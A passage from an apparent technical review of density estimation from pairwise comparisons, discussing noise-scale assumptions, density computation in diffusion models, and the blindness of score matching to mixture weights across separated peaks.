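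They also repeated the housing test with 220 pairwise comparisons instead of rankings. The two methods gave almost the same averages, such as 6.66 rooms per household for the scores and 6.68 for the flow, except on household size, where the flow gave 3.36 people and the scores gave 4.70 (the true value is 3.07). Both again put the average population at about twice the figure in the prompt. Either the language model did not use that figure, or both methods lean towards the wide, even spread from which the candidates were drawn.

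### What the score method assumes and costs

Learning a density from comparisons requires knowing both the type and the scale of the noise. If the scale is unknown, comparisons determine the density only up to a power. To test how much this matters, Mikkola and colleagues kept the assumed scale at 0.78 and varied the true one. On Onemoon2D, the distance was 0.36 when the true scale was 0.1, 0.37 when it matched the assumed 0.78, and 0.60 when it was 5. Changing the type of noise to normal made little difference. They conclude that the method is fairly robust.

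The test is lenient, though. With a true scale of 0.1, a perfect fit would be p* raised to the power 7.8, which has the same peaks but is much too narrow. Onemoon2D is already a thin crescent, so thinning it further moves most of the probability only a short way and has little effect on the Wasserstein distance. The fit would still be very misleading about how certain the expert was.

Computing the density at a point also takes more work than with a flow, which gives it in one pass through the network. A diffusion model can supply it by following the point along a path on which the noise level σ rises from almost zero to its maximum. This requires solving the differential equation dx/dσ = −σ · score(x, σ). The log-density is then

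log p(x) = log p_end(x_end) − ∫ σ · div score dσ,

where x_end is the end of the path, p_end is the nearly normal density at the highest noise level, and div, the divergence, measures how much the score spreads neighbouring points apart. This is the change-of-variables formula again, with infinitely many small steps instead of a few large ones. The normalising constant returns through p_end, a density whose total is known to be one.

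The equation can be hard to solve accurately at low noise levels, and the researchers say it is still an open question whether diffusion models give reliable densities at individual points. Their own method relies on such densities as weights in estimating τ. Sampling is also slow, taking about 0.03 seconds per sample with two variables and 1.2 seconds with 16 on their hardware.

### Scores and separated peaks

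Removing the constant by taking gradients also loses information when p* is positive in two separate regions and zero in between. Adding 1 to log p* throughout only one region leaves every gradient unchanged but changes how the probability divides between the two. Each region has its own constant, as each connected group of responses does, and requiring the total probability to be one removes only one of the two constants.

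Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, prove that two densities with equal scores must be equal if the region where they are positive is connected, but can differ if it consists of separate pieces. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already pointed out this limitation of score matching, the usual way of fitting a score to data, and Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) named it blindness in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*.

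In practice, a region of very low density is almost as bad as a gap. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two densities that mix the same two bell curves, which have standard deviation 1 and are centred on −5 and 5. The weights are 0.2 and 0.8 in one density, and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other. The scores of the two densities differ noticeably only within about half a unit of zero, where roughly three samples in a million fall, so we could not tell from any realistic dataset which weights are right.

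To solve this, they mix the data with samples from a broad density that fills the gap, learn the score of the mixture, and then subtract the broad density. In two tests, this reduced the KL divergence to the true density from 3.52 to 0.17 and from 0.22 to 0.01. The subtraction uses densities rather than gradients, so the method still requires an estimate of the normalising constant.

Diffusion models address this by adding noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the two bell curves makes them overlap heavily, so the score between them depends clearly on the weights. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for mixtures of normal densities under mild conditions, a low training loss across all noise levels guarantees accurate weights. It also shows that a poor choice of noise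 levels weakens this effect, and that sampling with only the noise-free score can get the weights wrong. However, *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) argues that the insensitivity to weights may persist, because the training loss also averages over noise levels at which the peaks are still separate.

Pairwise comparisons help here because an expert can compare points on different peaks directly. The reward model f learns from these choices, and they affect τ. Points between the peaks also win some of their comparisons, so the winners partly fill the gap. But in Langevin sampling, points can hardly cross a deep gap once the noise is low, so the share on each peak depends mainly on the higher noise levels, where multiplying by τ is only an approximation. The experiments don't test this severely, because the two Mixturegaussians targets each have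 four equally weighted peaks. They can't show whether the method would recover weights as unequal as 0.2 and 0.8.
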